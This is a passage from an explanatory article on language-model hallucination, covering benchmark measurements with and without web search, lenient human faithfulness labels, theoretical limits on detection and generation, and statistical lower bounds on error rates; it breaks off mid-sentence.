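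Fan and colleagues give an example of the second fault. A model cited SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, with the correct bibliographic details but described it as covering time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA's questions must have answers that do not change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would not have revealed the error.

Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks them for software that does not exist, such as an invented package or a call to a function that a real package lacks. An answer fails if it contains even one such error. Fan and colleagues scored all 200 programming conversations. To limit costs, they scored only 100 conversations from each of the other three fields, and up to five claims from each answer in those conversations.

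The table gives the percentage of claims that failed (for programming, of answers) for the two configurations that did best with web search.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
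| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Web search halved Opus 4.5's average failure rate, but almost all of the gain was on questions about research papers and medical guidelines. Search slightly worsened Opus 4.5's programming answers and GPT-5.2's legal ones. It mostly fixed the problem of invented sources. On research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%. However, 29.5% of its claims still had content that the reference did not support, as did 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues attribute part of the unsupported content to papers that exist mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found.

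A claim that fails this test can still be true, as when a model correctly describes a treatment but cites a guideline that never mentions it. Opus 4.5's rate of 60% therefore means that a doctor or lawyer who checked its citations would often find that they didn't support its claims, not that 60% of what it wrote was false.

The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content verdicts, and the judge agreed with their joint verdict on 87.9%. That is accurate enough to show that search helps, because the differences are so large, but not to certify a nearly perfect model, because false alarms could outnumber the few real faults, as they do with toxicity classifiers.

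The choice of questions affects the measured rate even more than the choice of judge. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 family models, without web search, had a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers about subjects that the web covers thoroughly. On HalluHard, GPT-5 without search failed on 71.8%. The tests differ in their judges and in what they count as support, but the gap is so wide that any hallucination rate quoted for GPT-5 needs to name the test. Short questions can become too easy once models can search. GPT-5 with web search got 95.1% right on SimpleQA, where an estimated 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, so there is hardly any room left to improve.

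In the HalluHard fields that required citations, failure rates rose as conversations went on, partly because models built on their own earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first round reappeared later. In programming, the failure rate fell because the conversations moved from broad requests to narrow fixes.

More reasoning before the answer helped some models more than others. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims with no reasoning and 25.7% with the most reasoning, but Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. At higher settings, Opus 4.5 cited more sources and made more claims, and each additional claim could also be wrong.

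Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions to learn when models decline to answer. Some were about invented artworks and papers, and others were about real but obscure ones. Models declined more often when the item was invented. The training data probably contains a little information about an obscure paper, enough for a plausible guess but not for a correct answer. Tests that ask only about invented things, like some in *HalluLens*, may therefore make models look more aware of their limits than they are.

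All of these models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Within each developer's range, the more capable models generally failed less often, and GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5 by 13 points without search. So current models would probably do better than 30% with search, but these scores are not enough to estimate by how much.

### The same question on another day

Most benchmarks include only one attempt at each question. Suppose one model always answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly and always fails the other 20, while another has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt. Both would score about 80%, but only the first has answers a user can rely on. Jackson and colleagues found that repeating their full test ten times barely changed a model's net score. Many individual answers could still have changed between runs, if about as many became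 right as became wrong.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, looked for such changes in 2026 by asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff compared the replies with answers they had prepared, judging accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

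In Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the sensitive ones. Some presented outdated rules as current, or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. Answers were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. The test can't yield a general error rate from 22 questions, but testing on a single day would have missed some of these faults.

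A chatbot can also make a new error after an earlier one is corrected. In another check, Full Fact found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had attributed an invented remark about the UK to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After Full Fact published a correction, Grok dropped the remark but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor.

Part of the variation comes from the random choice of tokens, which can change an answer within minutes. *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes an experiment in which researchers asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each of a set of research hypotheses was true or false. In 2025 it judged 72.9% of them correctly all ten times, up from 66.3% the year before. A few hypotheses received five verdicts of true and five of false. The answers from the chatbots that Full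 Fact tested may also have changed because a developer updated the model or because a web search returned different pages, and an outsider usually can't tell which cause was responsible.

### When people check summaries

Whether a whole text counts as faithful depends on how evaluators combine their verdicts on its parts. If 30% of claims fail, as they did for Opus 4.5 with search, and the failures are independent, an answer with five claims has a one-in-six chance of having no failed claims. The real chance is higher because failures tend to cluster. Under the usual rule for summaries, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Artificial Analysis applies a similar rule in a test of legal work, where a document with even one material hallucination gets no credit.

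In most collections of summaries used to test faithfulness, each summary has a single human label, "faithful" or "unfaithful". Researchers assume that the annotators followed the strict rule that every sentence must be faithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested that assumption and concluded that annotators often pass a summary if most of its sentences are faithful.

Five LLM judges rated every sentence separately, and the ratings were combined in two ways. Taking the minimum follows the strict rule, because one failed sentence brings the whole summary to 0. Taking the mean gives partial credit, so a summary with two good sentences and one bad one gets 0.67. If annotators apply the strict rule, their labels should correlate more closely with the minimum than with the mean.

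The mean matched the human labels better for all five judges in two of the four collections, and for three of the five judges in the other two. The table gives the correlations for the most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B.

| Collection | Summaries | Average sentences | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
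| DiverSumm | 563 | 8.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 3.6 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

Zhang and colleagues had to rule out the possibility that mistakes by the judges would produce the same pattern even if the annotators had been strict. The minimum is more sensitive to these mistakes than the mean, because a judge that wrongly fails one sentence out of eight lowers a perfect summary's score to 0. Zhang and colleagues prove that the comparison is still valid if a judge's error rate per sentence stays below a threshold, which they put at 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN, 32.2% for AggreFact-Other and 50% for the other two collections. They checked 492 sentences by hand, from 25 summaries in each collection, and every judge had an error rate below the relevant threshold.

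The small differences for AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm do not show that those collections are free of the bias. When Zhang and colleagues simulated AggreFact-CNN with 60% of its labels following the lenient rule, the mean's advantage was only 0.03. In the DiverSumm simulation, the advantage was zero with 40% lenient labels.

Zhang and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by auditing individual sentences. They picked out summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had objected to something. These made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN, 7% in DiverSumm, 14% in HaluEval and 40% in AggreFact-Other. An annotator then compared the disputed sentences from up to 25 of these summaries per collection with the source documents. The annotator found 61 of the 78 sentences unfaithful, with the share ranging from 50% in DiverSumm (5 of 10) to 89% in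 HaluEval (24 of 27). Taken at face value, these figures suggest that roughly three in ten of the summaries labelled faithful in AggreFact-Other contain an unfaithful sentence.

That estimate is rough because it rests on 28 sentences. The audit also covered only errors that all five judges had flagged. The judges were fairly small open models, and the weakest disagreed with the human check on up to 28.6% of sentences. Some of the confirmed errors are trivial, particularly in HaluEval, where some summaries included fragments of a website's navigation menu. The correlations also don't show whether annotators notice errors and forgive them or read too quickly to see them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the effort of checking every sentence leads people to judge by overall impression, which would be consistent with either explanation.

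Whichever it is, the labels are too lenient for measuring how often a summary is wholly faithful. They also distort the choice of automatic judges, which researchers usually rank by how well they agree with human labels. A judge that flags a false sentence the annotators accepted scores lower than one that accepts it too. Splitting texts more finely doesn't remove the problem, because Zhang and colleagues found that people had labelled even some single sentences faithful despite an unsupported detail.

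### What an automatic detector has to learn from

Counting hallucinations at scale, or stopping them before they reach a user, requires a program that recognises them. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues ask whether such a program can exist in principle.

Karbasi and colleagues treat the correct statements as an unknown set, which belongs to a known and possibly infinite list of sets. A detector receives examples of correct statements one after another and has access to a language model. It must determine whether the model's output stays within the correct set, and it succeeds if its answer eventually becomes right and remains so. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed only if the correct set itself could be worked out from the examples. Mathematicians have studied the problem of working out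 the set since the 1960s and know that it has no solution for most lists, so reliable detection from correct examples is impossible for those lists too.

A hotel with numbered rooms shows why. Suppose the only possible statements are "Room 1 exists", "Room 2 exists" and so on, and the hotel may have any finite number of rooms or infinitely many. The model asserts all of these statements, which is correct only if the hotel is infinite. If the detector sees only "Room 1 exists", repeated, it must eventually decide that the model is hallucinating, or it would be wrong forever about a one-room hotel. It then sees "Room 2 exists" until it reaches the same verdict about a two-room hotel, and so on for each further room. Continued forever, these examples name every room of an infinite hotel, so the model was right all along. But the detector keeps returning to the verdict that the model is hallucinating,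 so it never settles on the correct verdict.

Detection becomes possible when the examples include both true and false statements, each labelled as such. Karbasi and colleagues prove this for every list of sets that can be numbered one by one, including infinite lists. The detector checks whether the model asserts any statement that has been labelled false. In a hotel with two rooms, "Room 3 exists" will eventually appear with the label "false", and the detector can then permanently classify a model that asserts it as making false statements. In the infinite hotel that label never appears, so the detector never wrongly flags the model.

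Both results describe what happens eventually, given unlimited examples that arrive in the least helpful order. A detector could therefore still be right 99% of the time on ordinary text despite the negative result. The positive result doesn't guarantee that an affordable number of labels will be enough, and it assumes the labels are correct. Human annotators usually supply these labels, and in the summaries that Zhang and colleagues audited, they had marked dozens of unfaithful sentences as part of a faithful text.

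## Is there a proof that no program can avoid false answers?

No such proof exists, because a program that outputs only "I don't know" never gives a false answer. Researchers have proved that no program can answer every question correctly, and that on some subjects a program can avoid errors only by leaving answerable questions unanswered. The best-known proof is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) reports that an online encyclopedia and a journalist have cited results of this kind as a fundamental limit, and replies with the claim in its title.

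### The diagonal argument

Xu and colleagues treat a language model as a computable function, a program that takes any string of text, always finishes, and returns a string. They treat the truth as a second computable function, f, which gives each question s exactly one correct answer, f(s). During training, the model receives questions with their correct answers and may change after each one. It hallucinates with respect to f if, however many examples it has received, its answer to at least one question differs from f(s). Answers are judged against the world, as represented by f, and any difference counts, even a missing full stop.

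Xu and colleagues prove that no training procedure can guarantee a model that eventually matches f, whatever f is. They use diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models in some family, at every stage of their training, and all possible questions. One such list can include every current model. Three models and three questions are enough to show the construction.

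| | What is 3 + 8? | What is the capital of Australia? | What is the chemical symbol for gold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **11** | Sydney | Au |
| Model 2 | 11 | **Canberra** | Au |
| Model 3 | 12 | Canberra | **Au** |
| Constructed truth, f | 12 | Sydney | Ag |

The bottom row replaces each bold answer on the diagonal with a different one, so Model 1 is wrong on the first question, Model 2 on the second and Model 3 on the third. Applying the same rule to an endless list of models gives an f that every model gets wrong at least once. This f is computable, because a program can find the answer to question i by running model i and changing its output. If the answer to question i must instead differ from the answers of all the first i models, each model is wrong infinitely often. Model 3, for example, is then wrong on the third question and on every later one.

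The argument applies to any architecture, training data or prompt. It also applies to a model that checks its own answers, since the model and its check together are still a single program.

In the table, though, all three answers in bold are right. The models fail only because the construction makes 3 + 8 equal 12 and Sydney the capital of Australia. The theorem establishes that for every model there is some possible truth it fails to match, but this doesn't imply that the model fails to match the actual truth, which nobody constructed to contradict it. Xu and colleagues argue that the theorem applies to real models because their formal world is part of the real one, but a chatbot doesn't need to be right in every world that can be defined mathematically.

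Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) object in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that this definition of hallucination makes it much easier to prove that hallucination is unavoidable. Suppose a model sees only the beginning of a sequence of 0s and 1s and has to output the next digit. If the correct digit could be either 0 or 1, any answer the model gives will be wrong in one of the two cases.

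In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. A language model is itself a program, so if it must answer yes or no to every such question, it will sometimes be wrong. The correct answers are fixed facts, because whether a program stops doesn't depend on what any language model outputs. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the model will be wrong infinitely often. If it made only finitely many errors, a table could hold the corrections, and the model and table together would answer every question correctly, which Turing proved impossible.

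A model can make infinitely many errors and still make them rarely, just as there are infinitely many square numbers but only 1,000 among the first million whole numbers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) presents the infinite version of the diagonal argument as proof that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". That is correct for the constructed f, where Model 3 fails on every question after the second, but it doesn't follow for a truth that nobody designed to defeat the model.

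### If the program may abstain

Under Xu and colleagues' definition, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination because it differs from f(s). They later concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but maintain that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". A pocket calculator would also be wrong in any world where 3 + 8 is 12. Kalai and colleagues name Xu and colleagues among those they disagree with, and Kalai and colleagues' example of a database with a calculator is a counterexample in the actual world.

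That system can answer very few questions. In the April 2026 note *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura examines how many questions a program could answer without being wrong. The programs in the note always finish and output "yes", "no" or "abstain". A program is sound if every yes and every no is correct, and it covers a set of questions if it never abstains on them. Imamura shows that for some sets of questions, no sound program covers the set.

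The reason is a property called computable inseparability, which logicians had identified by the 1950s. Two groups with no members in common are computably inseparable if no program that always finishes can tell them apart, even when it may output anything for items in neither group.

We can define two such groups by what each program prints when it runs on its own source code. Programs in the first group print "left", programs in the second print "right", and all others print something else or never stop. Suppose a classifier labelled every program in the first group "left" and every program in the second "right", and could abstain or guess on the rest. A programmer could then write a program called Flip, which runs the classifier on whatever code it receives, prints "right" if the label is "left", and prints "left" otherwise.

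When Flip runs on its own code, it prints "right" if the classifier labels it "left" and "left" if the classifier labels it "right", so either label is wrong. If the classifier abstains, Flip prints "left", which puts it in a group that the classifier had to cover. A classifier can therefore avoid mislabeling Flip only by abstaining on a question that has a definite answer.

Imamura's own example comes from mathematics. Given a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, some statements are provable, some are refutable, and some are neither. No program that always finishes can output "yes" for every provable statement and "no" for every refutable one. A program could work through all possible proofs in order and would eventually find a proof or a refutation if one existed, but for a statement that has neither, the search would never end. The program therefore needs a rule for when to stop, and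 any such rule will end the search too early for some statements that are provable or refutable.

Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, does not have this problem, because a procedure exists that settles every statement in it. Xu and colleagues still list it among the subjects on which practical models must fail, because the time any such procedure needs grows doubly exponentially with the length of the statement. This limit applies to fast programs that have to answer. A fast program that may abstain could answer only the statements it can settle in time, which would reduce its coverage but not its accuracy. Imamura's theorem does not estimate how much coverage a real model loses by abstaining, so that has to be measured by experiment.

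### Producing valid text from examples

Many requests have more than one right answer. If a user asks for a true sentence about Canberra, the model needs to produce only one of countless good responses. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study a task of this kind in *Language Generation in the Limit* and reach a positive result.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe language generation as a game between an adversary and a generator. A "language" in this game is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences or all true statements on some subject. The adversary picks one language from a possibly infinite list that the generator also has. It then reveals the strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string appears eventually. After each example, the generator must output a string that has not yet appeared, and it is not told whether that string belongs to the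 language. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, every string it outputs belongs to the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a single algorithm succeeds for every list of languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

This is surprising because correct examples alone usually aren't enough to identify the language they come from, as with the hotel whose rooms go on forever. But a generator doesn't need to identify the language. Suppose the strings are integers and each language is an endless sequence with equal steps. If 5 and 8 have appeared, then 11, 14 and 17 must also be in the language, whether it starts at 5, starts at 2 or includes every integer.

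Now suppose each language also contains a finite number of stray integers that don't fit the sequence. The generator can never guarantee that its next output is valid, since all the examples so far might be strays. But a simple rule eventually works, which is to add the gap between the two largest numbers so far to the larger one. Once two numbers larger than every stray have appeared, all further outputs are valid, though the generator has no way to detect when this has happened.

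The general algorithm tracks which languages on the list fit all the examples so far, and generates from one that is contained in every earlier language that also fits. Eventually the language it picks is either the true one or a part of it, so the output is valid even if the pick is wrong. However, the picks may keep getting narrower, so a generator of true statements could end up producing only sums.

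### Validity against breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether this narrowing is necessary. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that it is for most lists of languages. They call a generator broad if, after enough examples, it can output every unseen string in the language.

The integers again show why a generator can't always be both valid and broad. Suppose the candidate languages are "all integers from −1 up", "all integers from −2 up" and so on, together with "all integers". The adversary reveals −1, 0, 1, 2 and continues upwards. The true language might start at −1, so a valid generator must eventually stop being able to output anything lower. Once it does, the adversary reveals −2 and continues upwards until the generator has ruled out everything below −2, then reveals −3, and so on. If this continues forever, the adversary reveals every integer, so the true language is "all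 integers" and the generator has kept ruling out valid numbers. A generator that never ruled them out would be broad here, but it would keep making errors if the true language started at −1.

The general theorem has two conditions:

- Correct examples must not be enough to identify the language, which holds for most lists of interest.
- There must be a procedure for determining whether the generator could ever output a given string. Any program that writes one token at a time meets this condition, even if it uses other software such as a code interpreter.

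Under the second condition, anyone could check which strings a generator can output, so a generator that was both valid and broad would reveal the language, contradicting the first condition. The result holds even if the examples arrive at random instead of in an order an adversary chooses. A follow-up, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), gives versions that don't need the second condition.

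A generator is valid here only if it has zero probability of outputting any false string. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every token some probability, so it is perfectly broad but never valid. The theorem rules out a model that is both valid and perfectly broad, but it does not rule out one that can say nearly everything true and very rarely says anything false.

A generator that eventually stops making errors can still limit its loss of breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that Kleinberg and Wei have since found an algorithm that makes only finitely many errors and still produces at least half of the language, for every list of languages that can be numbered. Half is the most any algorithm can guarantee in this game, because the generator may not repeat strings the adversary has already revealed.

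The conflict disappears if the generator also receives false strings labelled as false. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that it can then become both valid and broad for every list that can be numbered. They see this result as theoretical support for using human feedback in post-training. Karbasi and colleagues show that the same kind of labels also makes automatic detection possible.

### Permitted error rates

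In July 2026, Panigrahi and colleagues relaxed the rule that errors must eventually stop. Their generator may keep making errors forever, as long as the long-run share of steps with an error is at most some rate β.

This makes more languages manageable. For some collections, no generator can stop making errors, but one can make them so rarely that the error rate approaches zero, as it would if errors came only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Panigrahi and colleagues also prove that for every β above zero, there is a collection whose lowest achievable error rate is exactly β. For example, the lowest rate is 5% for one collection and 50% for another. For one extreme collection, no rate below 100% is achievable, because for any generator the adversary can choose a language and an order of examples for which the generator never produces a valid string.

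All the collections with such floors are uncountable, meaning they contain too many languages to number one by one. Any family of languages that people could specify with grammars or computer programs is countable, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm makes only finitely many errors on countable collections. A floor of 5% in this theory is therefore no reason to expect a chatbot's error rate to stay at or above 5%.

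### Two theorems whose premises fit real models poorly

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, claims that no model can combine truthfulness, information conservation, knowledge revelation and optimality when a question draws on several pieces of knowledge. Most of these properties describe the inside of the model rather than its answers. Karpowicz treats a model as an auction in which its components, such as the attention heads that relate words to one another, compete to influence the output.

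- Truthfulness means that each component does best by representing its own information accurately.
- Conservation means that the numerical values of all contributions sum to zero.
- Revelation means that no component with relevant information loses by contributing it.
- Optimality means that the answer is as close to the truth as the model's accessible knowledge allows.

One of the proofs assumes that the components' knowledge is statistically independent, which Karpowicz admits is usually too strong an assumption for neural networks. Another proof drops this assumption and has the model average its components' probabilities. Suppose one component gives Canberra, the correct answer, a probability of 90% and another gives it 80%, for an average of 85%. Each forecast's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The averaged forecast scores −0.1625, while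 the mean of the two components' scores is −0.1643. Because these figures differ, the contributions don't sum to zero, which violates conservation. The model would still most likely answer Canberra, so a violation of the four properties need not involve a false answer.

Karpowicz's example supports this reading. A user asks how some trade talks ended, and the model has information that the talks took place but not about their result. One sample reply states that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that the outcome is unknown. Karpowicz says this reply is truthful and uses the available knowledge, and objects only that users may find it unsatisfying.

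In a 2026 paper at the AI conference AAAI, Shi and colleagues claim that retrieval offers an "absolute escape" from hallucination. They model retrieval as an oracle that answers any question, and they define the truth as whatever the oracle returns, so a model that copies the oracle is always right by definition. A real search can return a false or outdated page, and a model can misreport a correct one, as models often did in the tests by Fan and colleagues. A search engine is also a program, so adding one to a model does not remove Turing's limit.

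### What the proofs imply for ordinary questions

The computability proofs apply only to infinite sets of questions. For any finite set of questions with definite answers, some program gets all of them right, because it could store the answers in a table. Questions that fit into 100 characters form a finite set, but 26 letters and a space can form about 10^143 strings of that length, so nobody could build the table, let alone find all the answers to put in it. Although a program that answers all these questions correctly exists in principle, a model is limited by what it can learn and store.

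Most everyday questions, such as when a museum opens or how much of a medicine to take, involve no difficult computation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not account for errors on problems within a model's computational abilities. Neither their proof nor Imamura's gives the share of ordinary questions on which a program must fail or abstain. Estimating an error rate requires further assumptions about how facts are distributed in the world and in the training data. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use such assumptions to derive lower bounds on the error rate.

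## Why does learning from finite data leave false statements?

A base model learns from finite text, which leaves out most facts about the world. It can infer some of the missing facts from patterns in the text, but many facts follow no pattern. Several groups of theorists have used such facts to estimate how often a base model will make false statements, even if its training text contains no errors.

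### Facts that no pattern predicts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes systematic facts from arbitrary ones. A model that has learned to compare numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that pair, so this fact is systematic. A stranger's birthday is arbitrary. The birthdays of a million other people give no clue to it, so a model that has never seen the date can only guess, with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

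Another of their examples is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. Software that suggests the next word on a phone should offer "sandwich" after "tuna", and it predicts people's messages better if it gives some probability to thousands of sentences like this one. But if the same software writes such sentences on its own, nearly all of them will be false, because most combinations of person, food, place and day never occurred. Pre-training rewards prediction, but people mostly use the resulting model to write.

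### Estimating what the training text leaves out

Suppose the training text contains 10,000 mentions of birthdays, each with a name and the correct date. 2,000 people are mentioned once each, and 500 famous people account for the other 8,000 mentions. How likely is the next birthday mention in similar text to be of someone whose birthday hasn't appeared before?

In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a way to estimate the chance that the next mention is of someone new. If we pick one of the 10,000 mentions at random and treat it as the next one, the person it names is missing from the other 9,999 only if they appear exactly once in the whole collection. That is true of 2,000 of the mentions, so the Good–Turing estimate is 20%. In general, the estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the total number of mentions, n, and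 its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

The estimate is a share of mentions, so it is 20% in this example even though 80% of the people appear only once. The model may have memorised the birthdays of all 2,000 of those people, so the estimate doesn't imply that it will get them wrong. Their number matters because it indicates how much the text leaves out.

### From missing facts to false statements

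Kalai and Vempala turn this estimate into a lower bound on a base model's error rate. For birthdays, the argument runs as follows.

1. About 20% of birthday mentions in the wider body of text are of people who are missing from the training text.
2. A model that gave those mentions no probability would predict badly, because the penalty −log p̂(x) is infinite when p̂(x) is zero. A calibrated model gives unseen birthday statements about as much probability in total as they have in real text, which is 20%.
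3. When the model generates birthday statements, about 20% of them will therefore be ones it has never seen.
4. The model has no way to tell which of the 365 dates is right for an unseen person, so only about one in 365 of these statements will be true. The other 364 make up about 19.9% of all the birthday statements it generates.

Calibration here concerns whole statements. Among the statements to which the model gives the same probability, that probability must equal their average frequency in real text. The general bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is

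hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 3r/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n).

M is the share of mentions whose fact appears only once, C is the model's miscalibration (from 0 to 1), r is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones, and n is the number of training documents. The bound rests on four assumptions:

- The documents come independently from one unchanging source, and each contains at most one fact of the relevant kind.
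- Everything in the training text is true.
- Plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths.
- Given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and they have the same expected frequency.

Real training text violates the second assumption, which probably leads to more errors. The last assumption matters most because it rules out any pattern that could separate unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. Birthdays do not quite satisfy it, since knowing a person's birthday rules out the 364 other dates. Kalai and Vempala also prove a looser version that allows for this but has a larger correction.

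Their correction terms can be large. At 99% confidence with 10,000 documents, the last term is only 0.06, but the third is 300 times r. The third term is negligible for lunches, because false combinations vastly outnumber true ones. For birthdays, r is 1/364, so the third term is 0.82, four times the estimate, and the original theorem guarantees nothing in that example.

In 2025, Kalai, Vempala and colleagues proved a version that suits birthdays better and allows for prompts and "I don't know" answers. With 99% confidence, a perfectly calibrated model's error rate is at least the share of mentions seen once, minus 2/364, minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The table applies this formula to three collections of different sizes.

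| Birthday mentions | Of people mentioned once | Estimated error rate | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | None |
| 10 million | 2 million | 20% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 200 million | 20% | 19% |

For 10,000 mentions, then, 20% is a sensible estimate but not a proven minimum.

A calibrated model need not make false statements at a much higher rate than this. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that repeats a memorised fact 80% of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and at most 20% of its statements are false.

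Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. They then deliberately made the model less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate.

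The bound does not explain every false statement. Models became notorious for inventing references, even though the bound for article titles is low. Few titles appear only once, because a published article's title usually appears in many places, such as its author's website and several indexes. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models that invent references may lack the capacity to store all the titles they have seen. Their result also does not cover unfaithfulness, where a model departs from a document in its input. They find no statistical reason for this, because software could in principle check the answer against the document.

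### Recognising a valid statement

Kalai and colleagues extend the argument from arbitrary facts to errors of every kind. They compare writing valid statements with the easier task of classifying a statement as valid or not. They prove that a base model that classifies badly must also write errors.

The test for the classification task is half valid statements, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half errors, picked at random from all plausible errors. Let E be the number of plausible errors and V the number of valid statements. A base model can take this test if we count a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The two error rates then satisfy

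writing error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − d,

where d measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to accepted statements and their actual frequency in real text.

To see where the inequality comes from, suppose a model accepts 10% of the errors in the test and rejects 20% of the valid statements. Errors and valid statements count equally, so its misclassification rate is the average of the two, 15%.

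There are E/10 accepted errors, and the model gives each a probability above 1/E, so together they make up more than 10% of its output. The rejected valid statements make up 20% of real text, so in a calibrated model everything below the threshold must also make up 20% of the output. At most V of the statements below the threshold are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/E, so they can fill very little of that 20% and errors must fill the rest. In total, errors make up about 30% of the output, which is twice the misclassification rate.

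The birthday estimate follows as a special case. A model that spreads its probability thinly over unseen birthdays rejects the 20% of valid statements that were not in its training data. Its misclassification rate is therefore 10%, and its error rate when writing is about 20%.

Pre-training tends to make d small. Suppose the accepted statements make up 70% of real text but the model gives them 80% of its probability. Scaling their probabilities down slightly and the others up would reduce the average penalty, so training should already have made that adjustment if the model is flexible enough. Calibration in this sense is a weak requirement, since a model can meet it even by giving every plausible string the same probability. In OpenAI's published measurements on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning, which fits this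 account.

### Why models misclassify statements

The inequality lets Kalai and colleagues apply decades of research on classification to language models. Models rarely misspell words, for example, because spelling follows patterns that they learn well. But birthdays are arbitrary facts, and no pattern separates a correct one from a wrong one, so there is none for a better-designed model to find.

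Other errors arise because a model is too weak for the task. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, because it uses only the words "out of". If "her mind" and "his mind" are the only possible endings, it will be wrong at least half the time. A model that uses more of the preceding words doesn't have this problem.

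Letter counting is a more recent case. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, it answered 2 or 3 each time. Other models gave answers as high as 7. The task is hard partly because the model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" instead of as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before answering, spells the word out and reliably counts the letters. The two models probably had similar training data, so DeepSeek-V3's error came mainly from a lack of ability rather than a lack of information.

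Besides errors in the training text, Kalai and colleagues list two further causes:

- Some questions require too much computation, such as decrypting a message without the key.
- Some prompts differ from anything common in the training text. A model may have seen many comparisons of feathers with lead but few that ask whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead.

Developers can reduce several of these errors with better models or cleaner data. But if a birthday is missing from the training text, they have to supply it or get the model not to answer.

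### When memory runs out

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove that a model with limited memory makes errors even if its only task is to accept statements that appeared in training and reject all others. Rejecting the others would be one way to avoid errors about unseen facts, but the model would still have to store which statements appeared in training.

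Guo and Li consider a setting in which true statements are scattered at random among far more plausible false ones. Training is perfect, and every statement outside the known set counts as false. The model gives each statement a confidence x between 0 and 1, with a penalty of −ln x if the statement is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false. These penalties are a form of those used in ordinary training. They ask which confidences need the least memory to achieve given average penalties.

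The answer is to give every true statement the same high confidence and most false ones a confidence of zero. But the model must also give some fraction q of the false statements exactly the same high confidence as the true ones. The memory this takes, in bits per true statement, is

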